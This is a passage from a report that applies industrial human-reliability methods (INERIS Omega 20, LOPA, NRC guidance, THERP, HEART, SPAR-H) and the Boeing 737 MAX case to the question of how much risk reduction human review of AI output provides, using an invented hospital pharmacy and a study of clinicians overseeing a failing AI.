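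This split helps to locate a weakness. In one of INERIS's worked examples, an operator must flood a chemical reactor with water if its temperature rises by more than 1°C a minute. In one version, the operator works out the rate from a temperature curve on a screen, where the scale may be marked only in steps of 5°C. The curve is easy to read, but detection is imperfect because there is no alarm and the operator may have stepped away from the reactor. Diagnosis is the more serious weakness because the operator must estimate a slope that the scale may barely show. In the other version, a computer calculates the rate and sounds an alarm throughout the workshop. INERIS gives credit only to the second version, even though the valve and the operator's training in chemistry could be identical in both.

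Only a step that stops the accident counts as the safety action. When an inspection finds a badly corroded pipe, the safety action is to shut down the installation or bypass the pipe before it leaks, while replacing the pipe is a repair. A pharmacist who reports a wrong dose to the software company may help future patients, but the current patient is safe only if someone blocks the order.

INERIS distinguishes two types of barrier by when they act. A verification barrier is a check made before a hazardous activity starts, like the pharmacist's approval before the patient gets the drug. A compensation barrier detects a deviation already under way and limits its effects, as when the nurse in the invented hospital checks for signs of an overdose after the first dose.

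INERIS rates only the practical steps that people take under a procedure, a permit-to-work system (written authorisation for hazardous jobs), an emergency plan or a management process such as training, not these arrangements themselves. A worker may prevent an explosion by measuring the gas in a tank before signing a permit, but not by signing alone. By the same reasoning, an analyst could rate what a company's reviewers do with a particular kind of output, but not its "human in the loop" policy.

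Analysts must study the work as people actually do it. INERIS requires a site visit and a working group that includes the operators, because written instructions leave out the adjustments people make under pressure, such as passing a task to a colleague in an emergency. INERIS also admits that its model is a simplification that leaves out safety culture, perception of risk and confidence in procedures, which can affect a barrier more than the factors it includes. If the barrier were a person reviewing AI output, the model would also leave out the reviewer's trust in the software.

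### The three screens

Before estimating a barrier's reliability, analysts apply three pass-or-fail tests. A barrier that fails any of them gets no credit, however skilled or conscientious the person involved is.

#### Independence from the cause

The operator and their equipment must be independent of the initiating event that caused the accident scenario, and that event must not make the barrier perform worse. If a tank overflows because its operator has fallen ill, the analyst cannot count on that operator to stop the overflow.

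Independence is harder to judge for verification barriers, because the same people often do the work and check it. INERIS counts a check as independent if it is done by a different person, or by the same person as part of a separate sequence of work. In its paint workshop example, an operator cleans a reactor, closes the valve at the bottom, and checks the valve before filling the reactor again. The check is independent if the operator does something else in between, such as checking the raw materials for the next mixture, but not if it is part of the cleaning.

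The process-safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) are stricter. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, they argue that someone who has caused a problem by mistake cannot reasonably be expected to act correctly later in the same sequence. Whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness, illness, faulty instructions or ignorance, may still be present an hour later. Their argument is stronger for misunderstandings than for slips. An operator who forgot to close the valve could well notice on the second visit, but one who has misunderstood which position is closed will get it wrong both times. An AI that checks its own draft after a pause is more like the second operator if the fault lies in its training or data.

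#### Effectiveness in real conditions

The task must achieve the safety goal if done as planned. INERIS asks whether the operator understands the danger and has the necessary skills, tools and up-to-date instructions. It also asks whether the conditions of the accident would prevent the operator from doing the task, for example by forcing them to walk through a fire to reach a valve.

Experience from drills can help answer these questions, but a badly designed drill is weak evidence. In the version of the reactor without an alarm, trainers tell the operators that the reaction is running out of control and ask them to respond. This gives away the diagnosis, which is the hardest part of the task. INERIS says that, on a cautious view, the poor training alone could justify giving the barrier no credit.

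#### Response time

A barrier's response time runs from when it starts working to when the safety action is complete, including the time spent looking for the problem. The response time must be well below the time the accident takes to develop. If a watchman passes a fuel tank every 90 minutes and needs about five more to start the extinguishing system, the analyst should assume a response time of 95 minutes, because the fire might begin just after he leaves.

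INERIS uses almost exactly these figures in an example where a firewall protects a nearby gas tank for two hours. A response after 95 minutes would be in time, but with little to spare. INERIS at first gives the watchman no credit, mainly because time pressure would put him under great stress. It gives him full credit after the site reduces his other duties and makes him record each round. This looks too generous, because those changes make a late round less likely but don't shorten the 95 minutes.

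For many verification barriers, this screen doesn't apply because the check only has to happen before the activity starts. A worker can take all afternoon to check a valve if nobody fills the reactor until the check is complete.

The invented nurse, by contrast, must act before the drug does lasting damage. Suppose she visits each patient every 60 minutes, takes 10 minutes to recognise and confirm an overdose, and needs 20 to obtain and give an antidote. She could then take up to 90 minutes to respond. That leaves plenty of time if lasting damage occurs after six hours, very little if it occurs after two, and none if it occurs after one.

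### The tests in layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, the method behind the tank overfill calculations, has tests similar to those of Omega 20. Engineers usually summarise its tests as requiring a protection layer to be specific to the accident, independent, dependable and auditable. Bridges and colleagues restate the 2015 criteria for human responses from AIChE's process safety centre and add their own advice on meeting them.

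"Specific" covers most of the same things as INERIS's effectiveness screen, including whether the person is strong enough to turn the valve and whether the response suits the plant's mode of operation, such as start-up. It also covers speed. Under Bridges and colleagues' rule, the response should take no more than half of the time before the accident becomes unavoidable, and the operator should have more than 10 minutes for work out in the plant, or more than 5 for work entirely from the control room.

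The operator's response in INERIS's reactor example would fail this rule even with the alarm. The accident takes 10 minutes to develop, so the operator may use at most 5, but the valve is upstairs in the plant, and the rule calls for more than 10 minutes for a response there. INERIS accepts the same barrier but gives it less credit because of the stress. The nurse would pass with the drug that acts after six hours but not with the one that acts after two. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, but they at least prevent an analyst from calling a response adequate when it finishes only a minute before the explosion.

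The other two tests require more than Omega 20's screens do. To show that a human response is dependable, a site should keep drill data showing statistically that its workers can complete the action in time. Everyone who might have to respond needs training, including those who cover for illness and holidays. To make the response auditable, the site must let someone check the training, the drills and the drill data, typically after one year and then every five years.

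The need for data has a large exception, however. Bridges and colleagues accept expert judgement alone for a standard level of credit if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, can respond alone in an emergency and can see whether the action has worked. A site could meet these conditions without ever timing a worker. Judgement alone may be reasonable for closing a clearly labelled valve in response to a loud alarm, but it would be a poor basis for a review where the main difficulty is noticing that anything is wrong.

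### Feasible and reliable

American nuclear plants have relied on people to make up for missing equipment. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to prevent a single fire from disabling such systems together, either with barriers or with a combination of distance, fire detectors and automatic extinguishers. In the early 1990s a widely used barrier material, Thermo-Lag, turned out not to withstand fire for as long as required. Some plants compensated by planning to have operators work valves and switches by hand, without seeking the NRC's approval. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that this did not comply with the rules.

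The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) provides the criteria for judging such plans. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the available time. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high rate of success, under varying conditions. In the NRC's example, an action that succeeds in one attempt out of three is feasible but not necessarily reliable.

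The plant first has to calculate how long the operators would have before the damage was done. It then estimates how long they would need to notice the fire, find the right procedure, collect their equipment, travel to the valve, turn it and confirm the result. At least one established crew, chosen at random, demonstrates the task to test this estimate. If the crew takes too long, the plant can change the task or add staff, but if that doesn't work, it should use another form of protection, such as a fire barrier.

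A successful demonstration shows only that the action is feasible. The plant also needs a time margin, because a real fire could add smoke, noise, a locked door, a stiff handwheel or breathing equipment that obscures the operator's view, and some crews are slower than others. An expert panel convened for the NRC in 2004 suggested that the available time should be twice the demonstrated time, but the NRC presents this factor as an illustration and does not require it. The people who carry out the action must also be free of other duties during the fire, so a plant can't count the same person as both a firefighter and a valve operator.

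Meeting these criteria can require a lot of concrete evidence. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment operators would handle, sketches of the fire areas, and estimates of how soon smoke detectors would respond.

More general guidance from the NRC (2016) applies to any manual action that a plant counts on for safety. It replaced an earlier appendix on defence in depth, the use of several different layers of protection, and has four phases:

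1. The plant analyses the time available and the time required, and justifies the margin between them. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single plausible mistake.
2. People who did not carry out the analysis check it, with at least two methods if the margin is under 30 minutes.
3. All the operating crews perform the action in a realistic simulator. Every crew must finish in time with the margin included, so a good average cannot hide a slow crew.
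4. The plant monitors whether operators keep the ability, because changes in equipment, procedures or training can erode it.

Participants in the third phase must be the people who would normally do the job, and they may use only the alarms and displays that would still work during the accident. The guidance is especially relevant to software. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) deals with hidden design defects in digital control systems that could disable several safeguards at once. If operators are the backup for such a failure, the NRC wants the simulator tests to include a range of digital faults, including failures of the displays the operators depend on. If a plant cannot get the manual action to work, it should consider automating the action.

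### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A system called MCAS was designed to push the aircraft's nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Before each crash, one of these sensors falsely showed too steep an angle, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

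Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to compensate for unwanted movement of the stabiliser. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, pull back on the controls and use electric switches to return the stabiliser to its proper position. It also assumed that, if necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser and cut the power to its motor.

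On these assumptions, Boeing classified a false activation in normal flight as "major", a fairly low category of severity. American guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with about once in a billion for a catastrophic one. Relying on the pilots therefore lowered how reliable the equipment had to be, and Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading.

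According to the NTSB, Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could set MCAS off. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but did not face the other warnings that a false sensor reading would cause. Like the drill at INERIS's reactor, the test removed much of the difficulty of diagnosis.

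A 2012 simulator test should also have worried Boeing. One of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and considered the outcome catastrophic, according to the US House transportation committee's report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing withheld this result from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certified the aircraft.

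In its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610, Indonesia's transport safety committee described what the crew faced. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Boeing's manuals had given the pilots no guidance on MCAS. When they raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times while the first officer looked for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed over the controls. The first officer's corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The memorised procedure described a stabiliser that moved continuously, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the electric switches and could start again five seconds later, so the symptoms did not clearly match the procedure.

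A different crew had flown the same aircraft the previous day with the same fault. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had an advantage over both, because after the first crash the authorities had reminded airlines of the runaway stabiliser procedure. According to the Ethiopian investigators' 2019 preliminary report, the pilots cut the power but could not then move the stabiliser with the hand wheel, which is very hard to turn at high speed. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

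The pilots' response did badly on all three of INERIS's screening criteria. The sensor fault that triggered MCAS also produced false warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to respond. The hand wheel did not work in the conditions the second crew faced, and a delay of a few seconds could determine whether a crew recovered the plane or crashed.

There is still some disagreement about how much the pilots could have done. In its 2022 comments on the final Ethiopian report, the NTSB accepted that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. The safe landing in Indonesia makes this plausible, but shows at most that the response was feasible. One of the three crews in these reports landed safely, the same success rate as in the NRC's example of an action that is feasible but may not be reliable.

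### Two versions of the pharmacist's review

In the invented pharmacy, suppose a child weighs 14 kg and needs a drug at 5 mg per kilogram. The right dose is 70 mg, but the AI drafts 700 mg. In the first version of the review, the pharmacist's screen shows only the AI's summary, which reads "700 mg, appropriate for the patient's weight".

This review fails the independence screen. The pharmacist had no part in the mistake, but the summary comes from the program that made the error. The fault that produced the wrong dose can also produce a reassuring summary, much as the faulty sensor both triggered MCAS and confused the pilots.

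The pharmacist could restore the review's independence by opening the patient's record in another program and recalculating the dose, but an analyst should find out whether pharmacists do this. If one pharmacist has 150 hours a month to review 10,000 orders, the average is 54 seconds per order. If opening the record and recalculating takes 90 seconds, checking every order this way would take 250 hours. The pharmacist has to skip the record for many orders and can't tell from the summary which ones are dangerous, so the review also fails on effectiveness.

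In most of the industrial examples, a plant operator responds to an alarm or some other sign of trouble. The pharmacist instead has to find ten dangerous orders among 10,000 that look much the same, so the screen must make the error visible without an alarm.

In the second version, the screen takes the weight from the patient's record and the dosing rule from the hospital's drug list. A separate program divides the drafted dose by the weight and shows the result, 50 mg per kilogram, next to the permitted 5. The pharmacist no longer depends on the AI's account of its own work. Three pharmacists share the orders, which gives them 450 hours a month, or an average of 162 seconds per order. If a check still takes 90 seconds, they have time for phone calls and difficult cases, although the hospital would also need to see whether they have enough time during its busiest hours.

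The review passes the response-time screen because the dispensing cabinet stays locked until a pharmacist approves the order. A slow check delays treatment but doesn't let an overdose through. If the software instead released every order left unanswered for 30 minutes, a queue on a busy morning could let an overdose through before a pharmacist checked it.

The lock must work too, because even a perfect review by the pharmacist is no use if the cabinet opens after a rejection. INERIS evaluates the human and technical parts of a mixed barrier separately. It has since applied its criteria to a "dead-man" system for unloading chemical tankers, partly to determine whether that barrier was human, technical or mixed.

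To demonstrate the second version the way the NRC requires of nuclear plants, the hospital would test every pharmacist who does these reviews, including those on night shifts and holiday cover. The pharmacists would use the real screen at the normal pace, with interruptions, and some orders would contain errors that nobody had pointed out. If the testers announced that one of the next five orders was wrong, they would repeat the mistake of the trainers at INERIS's reactor.

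The second version still passes only for the scenario in the table, an error in the AI's arithmetic. In the earlier example, four of the ten dangerous drafts each month come from a wrong weight in the patient's record. If the record gives a child's weight as 140 kg, the new screen shows exactly 5 mg per kilogram for a 700 mg dose, and the review fails the independence screen again. To cover those four orders, the pharmacist would need a weight that doesn't come from the record, such as one from a fresh weighing on the ward.

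## How much risk reduction may be claimed

The pharmacist's redesigned review passed the screens for errors in the AI's arithmetic, so it can work. To use it in the formula for the frequency of harm, an analyst also needs the probability that the review misses an error, which nobody can measure before the review is in use. Engineers designing a plant have the same problem with its operators, so they usually use a published figure, score the task against a checklist, or estimate the chance of failure from the parts of the task.

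### Published figures

HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, a PFD of 0.1. A site may be able to achieve a PFD of 0.01, but no better. To claim 0.01, it must have taken exceptional care over things like alarm management, instructions and training, and must monitor and review those arrangements. If a site claims a PFD below 0.1 for a response to an alarm, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety system, which must meet a formal reliability standard. Under the industry guidance that HSE cites for such alarms, the site should also state and verify the operator's workload and performance.

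INERIS quotes a different set of values from IEC 61511-3, part of an international standard for safety systems in the process industry. A trained person who is not under stress has a PFD between 0.0001 and 0.01. An operator answering an alarm has a PFD of 0.1, and a person under stress has a PFD of 0.5 to 1. These values span a factor of 10,000, so the result depends mostly on whether the analyst describes the person as trained or as stressed. INERIS also points out that the values do not account for the nature of the task or its surroundings.

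*LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) describes the process-safety norm in layer of protection analysis as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 if the operator has at least 20 minutes and can finish the response in that time. Some companies accept 10 or even 5 minutes for work done entirely in a control room. Ordinary studies normally allow nothing better than 0.1, although specialists often use 0.01 when the operator has more than 40 minutes. Even if a site optimised every working condition, Bridges and Clark would expect a PFD of about 0.05 for an alarm response, which they would round up to 0.1. They also reject the belief, held in some organisations, that a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim 0.1.

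The table shows what each figure would mean in the invented pharmacy, where ten dangerous drafts a month reach the pharmacist.

| Situation | Published PFD | Dangerous orders reaching patients each month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained person, no stress (IEC 61511-3) | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Operator action at best (HSE) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Alarm response in optimal conditions (Bridges and Clark) | About 0.05 | 0.5 |
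| Typical operator action (HSE) or alarm response (IEC 61511-3) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Person under stress (IEC 61511-3) | 0.5 to 1 | 5 to 10 |

The hurried pharmacist, who misses a dangerous order with probability 0.8, falls in the last row. A hospital that assumed the typical figure of 0.1 would expect one dangerous order a month to get through, but eight would.

### Rare alarms and frequent errors

Engineers classify safety systems by how often they have to act. HSE puts the boundary between low and high demand at once a year, with exactly once a year counting as low. Engineers describe a low-demand system's reliability by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), and a high-demand system's by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

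The valve from the earlier example, which fails unnoticed once in ten years and has a PFD of about 0.05, shows why the distinction matters. With one demand every ten years, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives a sensible estimate of one accident in 200 years. With 120 demands a year, the same calculation gives six accidents a year, far too many for a valve that breaks only once a decade. The first demand after the valve breaks would cause an accident and the site would then repair the valve, so the true rate would be about one accident in ten years.

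The pharmacist in the invented example faces ten demands a month, or 120 a year, far above the boundary. But a failure rate per hour would not describe this review well either, because a pharmacist who misses one overdose may catch the next an hour later, whereas a broken device keeps failing until someone repairs it. The number of misses therefore grows with the number of dangerous orders, and a miss probability of 0.1 means 12 missed orders a year. The hospital needs to know what share of dangerous orders the pharmacist misses, ideally measured on its own orders.

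The PFD of 0.1 for an alarm response is also a probability per demand, but it is a poor substitute for that measurement because the pharmacist has no alarm. Long stretches without a fault may also affect how carefully people look, and in the pharmacy 999 of every 1,000 orders are fine. INERIS warns that workers whose rounds have never turned up a problem may gradually become convinced that the rounds are pointless, and recommends surprise visits or sampling to keep them attentive.

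### Scoring a review with Omega 20

Omega 20 replaces the single published figure with a score that depends on the working conditions. A barrier that has passed the screens starts at confidence level 2, which is worth a risk reduction factor of 100. The working group then examines detection, diagnosis and action, with two requirements for each:

- For detection, the information must be easy to obtain, and the operator must be available and committed to the task.
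- For diagnosis, the information must be explicit and sufficient, and any guidance must make the right action easy to choose.
- For action, stress must be acceptable, and the task must be simple.

The group deducts nothing for a step that meets both requirements, one level if the step meets either requirement only fairly well, and two levels if it fails either one. The group then subtracts the total deductions from 2, with a minimum of 0, and uses the resulting level to determine the credit. If several people share the barrier and their roles or means of communication are unclear, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

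| Confidence level | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.1 or more | 1 |

In INERIS's paint workshop, the operator checks the reactor's bottom valve about 1,000 times a year. The handle's position shows whether the valve is closed, and closing it is easy, so neither diagnosis nor action lowers the check's level. But the operator could confuse the valve with another reactor's, and may resent a repetitive check that involves going up and down stairs. Both weaknesses affect detection, and together they lower the check by one level, to level 1.

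In another example, an operator measures the acidity of a mixture before heating it, because the wrong acidity could make the reaction run out of control. The measurement is simple, but the operator may be running several reactors at once, so this check also drops to level 1. It could have dropped to 0, because if the measurement comes at the end of a shift, the next operator might start the reaction without knowing the result. The site prevents this with overlapping shifts and a written handover. A pharmacy would need something similar for a rejected order that is still waiting for the doctor's reply when the pharmacist goes home.

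Scoring the invented pharmacist this way is only an analogy, because INERIS designed Omega 20 for major accidents at industrial sites and its levels have no established meaning for medication orders. It still shows how details of the work affect the credit. Suppose, for simplicity, that all ten dangerous drafts are arithmetic errors, the kind for which the redesigned review passed the screens. The display shows the drafted dose per kilogram next to the permitted one, so the information is easy to find and interpret. Rejecting an order takes one click, and there is no time pressure because the cabinet stays locked. The weak point is commitment, since the task is as repetitive as the valve check and almost never turns up an error. That lowers the score by one level, so the review is credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10, and the hospital may assume that one dangerous order a month gets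 through.

Now suppose the drug list gives the limit per day while the AI drafts single doses, so the pharmacist has to convert between them. INERIS names unit conversion as a possible source of error in diagnosis, so the review loses a second level and drops to level 0. The hospital must then assume that all ten dangerous orders reach patients. Showing the limit and the dose in the same units on the screen would restore the factor of 10.

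Under this scoring, two mild weaknesses in detection lower the barrier's level by one, but one in detection and one in diagnosis lower it by two, even though the operator may be no more likely to fail in the second case. The scoring also starts from a generous level, so a barrier keeps a higher level if the working group overlooks a weakness.

The French environment ministry's guidance for inspectors is stricter than INERIS's. Without special justification, the ministry limits a barrier to level 1 if the barrier depends on the operator who runs the process, and to level 2 if it depends on someone else who repeats the check. Under certain conditions, INERIS allows level 2 for an operator acting alone.

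#### When the PFD is exactly 0.1

The two conventions give different results for a reviewer who misses exactly one dangerous item in ten, a PFD of 0.1. The usual practice in layer of protection analysis is to claim a risk reduction factor of 10, but Omega 20's table places 0.1 at level 0, where no reduction may be claimed. For the same pharmacist, an analyst using the first convention would expect one dangerous order a month to reach patients, and an analyst using the second would plan for ten.

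The disagreement comes from how INERIS defines its classes. It credits each class with roughly the worst performance in it, so a PFD of 0.02 and one of 0.09 both earn a factor of 10. Level 0 covers everything from 0.1 to 1, and its worst case is a reviewer who catches nothing. (INERIS is inconsistent about the next boundary, placing a PFD of exactly 0.01 in level 1 in its table and in level 2 elsewhere.)

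This rounding is reasonable when nobody knows the true figure. But if a hospital has good evidence that its pharmacists miss 10% of dangerous orders, planning as if they miss all of them would ignore that evidence. An analysis that uses classes should therefore state which convention it follows and give the underlying estimate if there is one.

### Building an estimate from the parts of a task

Human reliability analysis is a set of methods for identifying how people might fail in a system and estimating how often they will. Nuclear engineers developed much of it. According to *P-203*, a training course for the NRC (Boring and Gertman, 2016), analysts in a typical reactor study first describe the possible failures and the factors that influence them. They then make rough estimates for all the failures and detailed ones for a few dozen.

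The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States set out in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst breaks the task into steps and draws a tree in which each step either succeeds or fails. As Hanover College's *Calculation of Human Error Probability* explains, the probability at each branch depends on what happened before it, and the probabilities of the failures at the ends of the branches add up to the overall error probability.

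Suppose the pharmacist must find the drafted dose per kilogram, find the permitted dose and compare the two, and that leaving out any of these steps lets an overdose through. THERP's figure for leaving out a step when people ignore the written procedure is 0.05. The chance of a miss is then

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.95^2 \times 0.05 \approx 0.14$$

For a short checklist that people tick off correctly, THERP's figure is 0.001 per step, which gives a total of about 0.003. If the pharmacist really uses the checklist, the expected number of dangerous orders therefore falls from 1.4 a month to 0.03. Both results are probably too low, because they count only omitted steps and not errors such as misreading a number. Bridges and Clark add that THERP's figures for omissions assume good conditions, such as control of fatigue and practice at least once a year.

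HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, takes less work. The ergonomist Jeremy Williams published it in the 1980s. The analyst chooses a general type of task with a known error probability and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. A routine, highly practised and rapid task has a base probability of 0.02. A shortage of time to detect and correct errors can multiply this by up to 11, and the analyst judges how much of that maximum applies. If the analyst chooses 40%, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1) = 5, and the pharmacist's miss probability is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. But another analyst might describe the review as a fairly simple task that people do quickly or with scant attention, which has a base probability of 0.09. The same multiplier then gives 0.45.

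The NRC's own simplified method is SPAR-H. An analyst using it first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, according to the NRC, and then rates factors such as stress, complexity and training. After calculating a probability from these ratings, the analyst adjusts it for dependence on earlier errors and applies a minimum value, so that a long chain of favourable ratings cannot produce an implausibly small number. The base probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. If a diagnosis had multipliers that came to 200, simple multiplication would give a probability of 2, which is impossible. SPAR-H has a correction for tasks with several bad ratings:

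$$\frac{0.01 \times 200}{0.01 \times (200 - 1) + 1} \approx 0.67$$

Bridges and Clark work through a similar calculation for an overheating chemical tank. A control-room operator hears the alarm and contacts a colleague outside, who turns a water cannon on the tank. They multiply the base probability of 0.01 by 1 for the length of the procedure, 1.57 for how rarely the alarm sounds, 6 for stress, 5 for communication and 0.1 for feedback. This gives 0.047, which they round up to 0.1. If the operator could start the water from the control room and watch the tank on video, the communication factor would drop to 1 and the feedback factor to 0.05, giving 0.005, which they round up to 0.01.

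Their factor for practice shows how hard it can be to apply such a formula to the review of AI output. The factor is the fourth root of 12/N, where N is the number of "activities or alarms" a year, so people who do a task more often are assigned a lower error probability. If the pharmacist's activity is handling a dangerous order, there are 120 a year and the factor is 0.56. If it is handling any order, there are 120,000 and the factor is 0.1. The second choice cuts the estimated error probability by a factor of almost six, but it assumes that approving safe orders is good practice for catching dangerous ones, when it may only be practice at approving.

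### How well the estimates hold up

Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, describes the handbook's figures as "derived" and generic. An analyst has to judge how well they fit a particular task, and analysts' judgments can differ.

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how much this matters by having 15 teams of experts from 11 countries estimate the probability of human failure in the same sequence of events at a nuclear site. INERIS gives no figures for how far apart their estimates were. It reports that the methods were difficult to apply, the results were sensitive to expert judgement, and the teams took too little account of the organisation and its culture. INERIS thinks newer methods have dealt with some of the criticisms but that uncertainty and sensitivity to judgement remain.

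Later researchers compared estimates with observed error rates, because teams could agree and still be wrong. In *The validation of three Human Reliability Quantification techniques* (1997), Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 British practitioners to estimate error rates for 30 tasks whose actual rates the researchers knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method, JHEDI. Overall, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the observed rate. For 23 of the 30 practitioners, the estimates correlated significantly with the observed rates, which suggests that the methods can help distinguish riskier tasks from safer ones.

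More recently, an international study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real operating crews in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Different methods often gave very different predictions for the same action. The study could not show which of the lower predicted failure probabilities were right, because its first scenario had only 14 crews. If the true probability of failure were 0.1, all 14 would still succeed about 23% of the time. Success in a simulator may also be a poor guide to success in an emergency. When the NRC compared a shortened version of THERP with operators' results in simulator examinations, it warned against drawing direct conclusions about real accidents.

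All of this evidence comes from industrial work, much of it in control rooms. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have argued that understanding and modeling the cognitive side of human performance has become more important. Reviewing AI output is almost entirely cognitive, since the hard part is noticing an error, after which the reviewer only has to click "reject".

### Whether broad classes are good enough

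INERIS uses broad classes because it partly accepts the objection that these numbers are guesses. An analyst who can't tell 0.03 from 0.06 can still place a barrier in the class between 0.01 and 0.1, and Omega 20 credits the barrier only with the worst performance in that class. Omega 20 also allows no human failure probability below 0.01, however good the conditions.

Broad classes make small estimation errors harmless. If a pharmacist's true miss probability is 0.06 and the analyst estimates 0.03, the credit is a factor of 10 either way, and the hospital is slightly safer than it assumes. The minimum failure probability also stops an analyst from using the most optimistic figure in IEC 61511-3, which would give a factor of 10,000.

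In Kirwan's study, 28% of the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of ten, which is the full width of a class. Rounding up usually gives a much smaller safety margin. Rounding Bridges and Clark's 0.047 up to 0.1 gives a margin of about two, yet they say fatigue alone can multiply error rates by up to 20. If the workers at the chemical tank were tired enough to fail three times as often, the true figure would be about 0.14, and a claim of 0.1 would be too optimistic. Choosing a class is therefore conservative only if the analyst has understood the working conditions.

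The case for claiming a risk reduction factor of 100 for an unmeasured review of AI output is therefore weak. A factor of 10 may be defensible where the review passes the screens, the error is easy to see and the reviewers have enough time, but it remains an assumption. The safest starting point is to keep the review but claim no risk reduction for it.

The estimates can still be useful for design. Sandia also intends the handbook to help people recognise equipment, procedures and working practices that make errors more likely, so that they can consider improvements. Even without knowing whether the miss probability is 0.05 or 0.2, an analyst can see that the pharmacist shouldn't have to convert units.

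An organisation can also check whether its decision depends on the guess by calculating the risk with and without the credit. Suppose the invented hospital will accept at most one dangerous order a year, and its dispensing cabinet has an independent automatic dose limit. If the dose limit has a PFD of 0.001, about 0.12 dangerous orders a year get through even with no credit for the pharmacist, so the hospital can go ahead without deciding how much credit to give. If the dose limit has a PFD of 0.05, 6 a year get through without credit and 0.6 with a factor of 10. The hospital then meets its target only if the pharmacist misses no more than one dangerous order in six, and it needs better evidence of that than a published table before it relies on the review.

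## How well people catch the errors of machines

Most published figures for plant operators describe people answering alarms. Researchers have also run experiments closer to the pharmacist's job, in which people judge the output of an AI that is sometimes wrong. Before an organisation has data on its own reviewers, an assessor can use these experiments to make a rough estimate of the miss probability. The estimate is rough because many of the experiments report only how often people are right overall, while the miss probability depends only on the cases where something is wrong. Nearly all of the experiments also contain far more errors than a working system would.

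### Doctors and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had edited its answers so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that something was broken.

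Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The last figure is the most useful for safety because the AI was wrong about every recording in that block. Participants therefore overruled 58% of its wrong recommendations and accepted the other 42%. Even 58% may overstate their ability to catch errors, because there were only two possible answers and random guessing would have scored 50%. Scores in the last block also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, compared with the 16 or so that chance alone would give with ten recordings each.

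Few people realised that the AI was getting worse. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a technique that psychologists call cognitive forcing. It did not help, and in the last block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI, although their unaided answers had not become less accurate. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier studies of timing. In one experiment, physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own first diagnosis.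 In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice from the start, and rarely changed their minds when it came later.

By the removal test, reviewers made the results worse in the first block, where the AI alone would have scored 90%. In the last block, the AI alone would have scored zero, and reviewers corrected more than half of the cases. A hospital might accept a small loss of accuracy in normal months in return for protection against a breakdown, but on these figures the protection is weak.

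The AI was wrong about 20 of the 40 recordings, and half of the recordings were abnormal, so the trial can't show how people handle rare errors. The participants also saw no patient and had no other clinical information. The AI always got worse in the same order, so tiredness could explain part of the decline, although the group that answered first did not get worse at judging the recordings unaided.

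### Wrong advice from a language model

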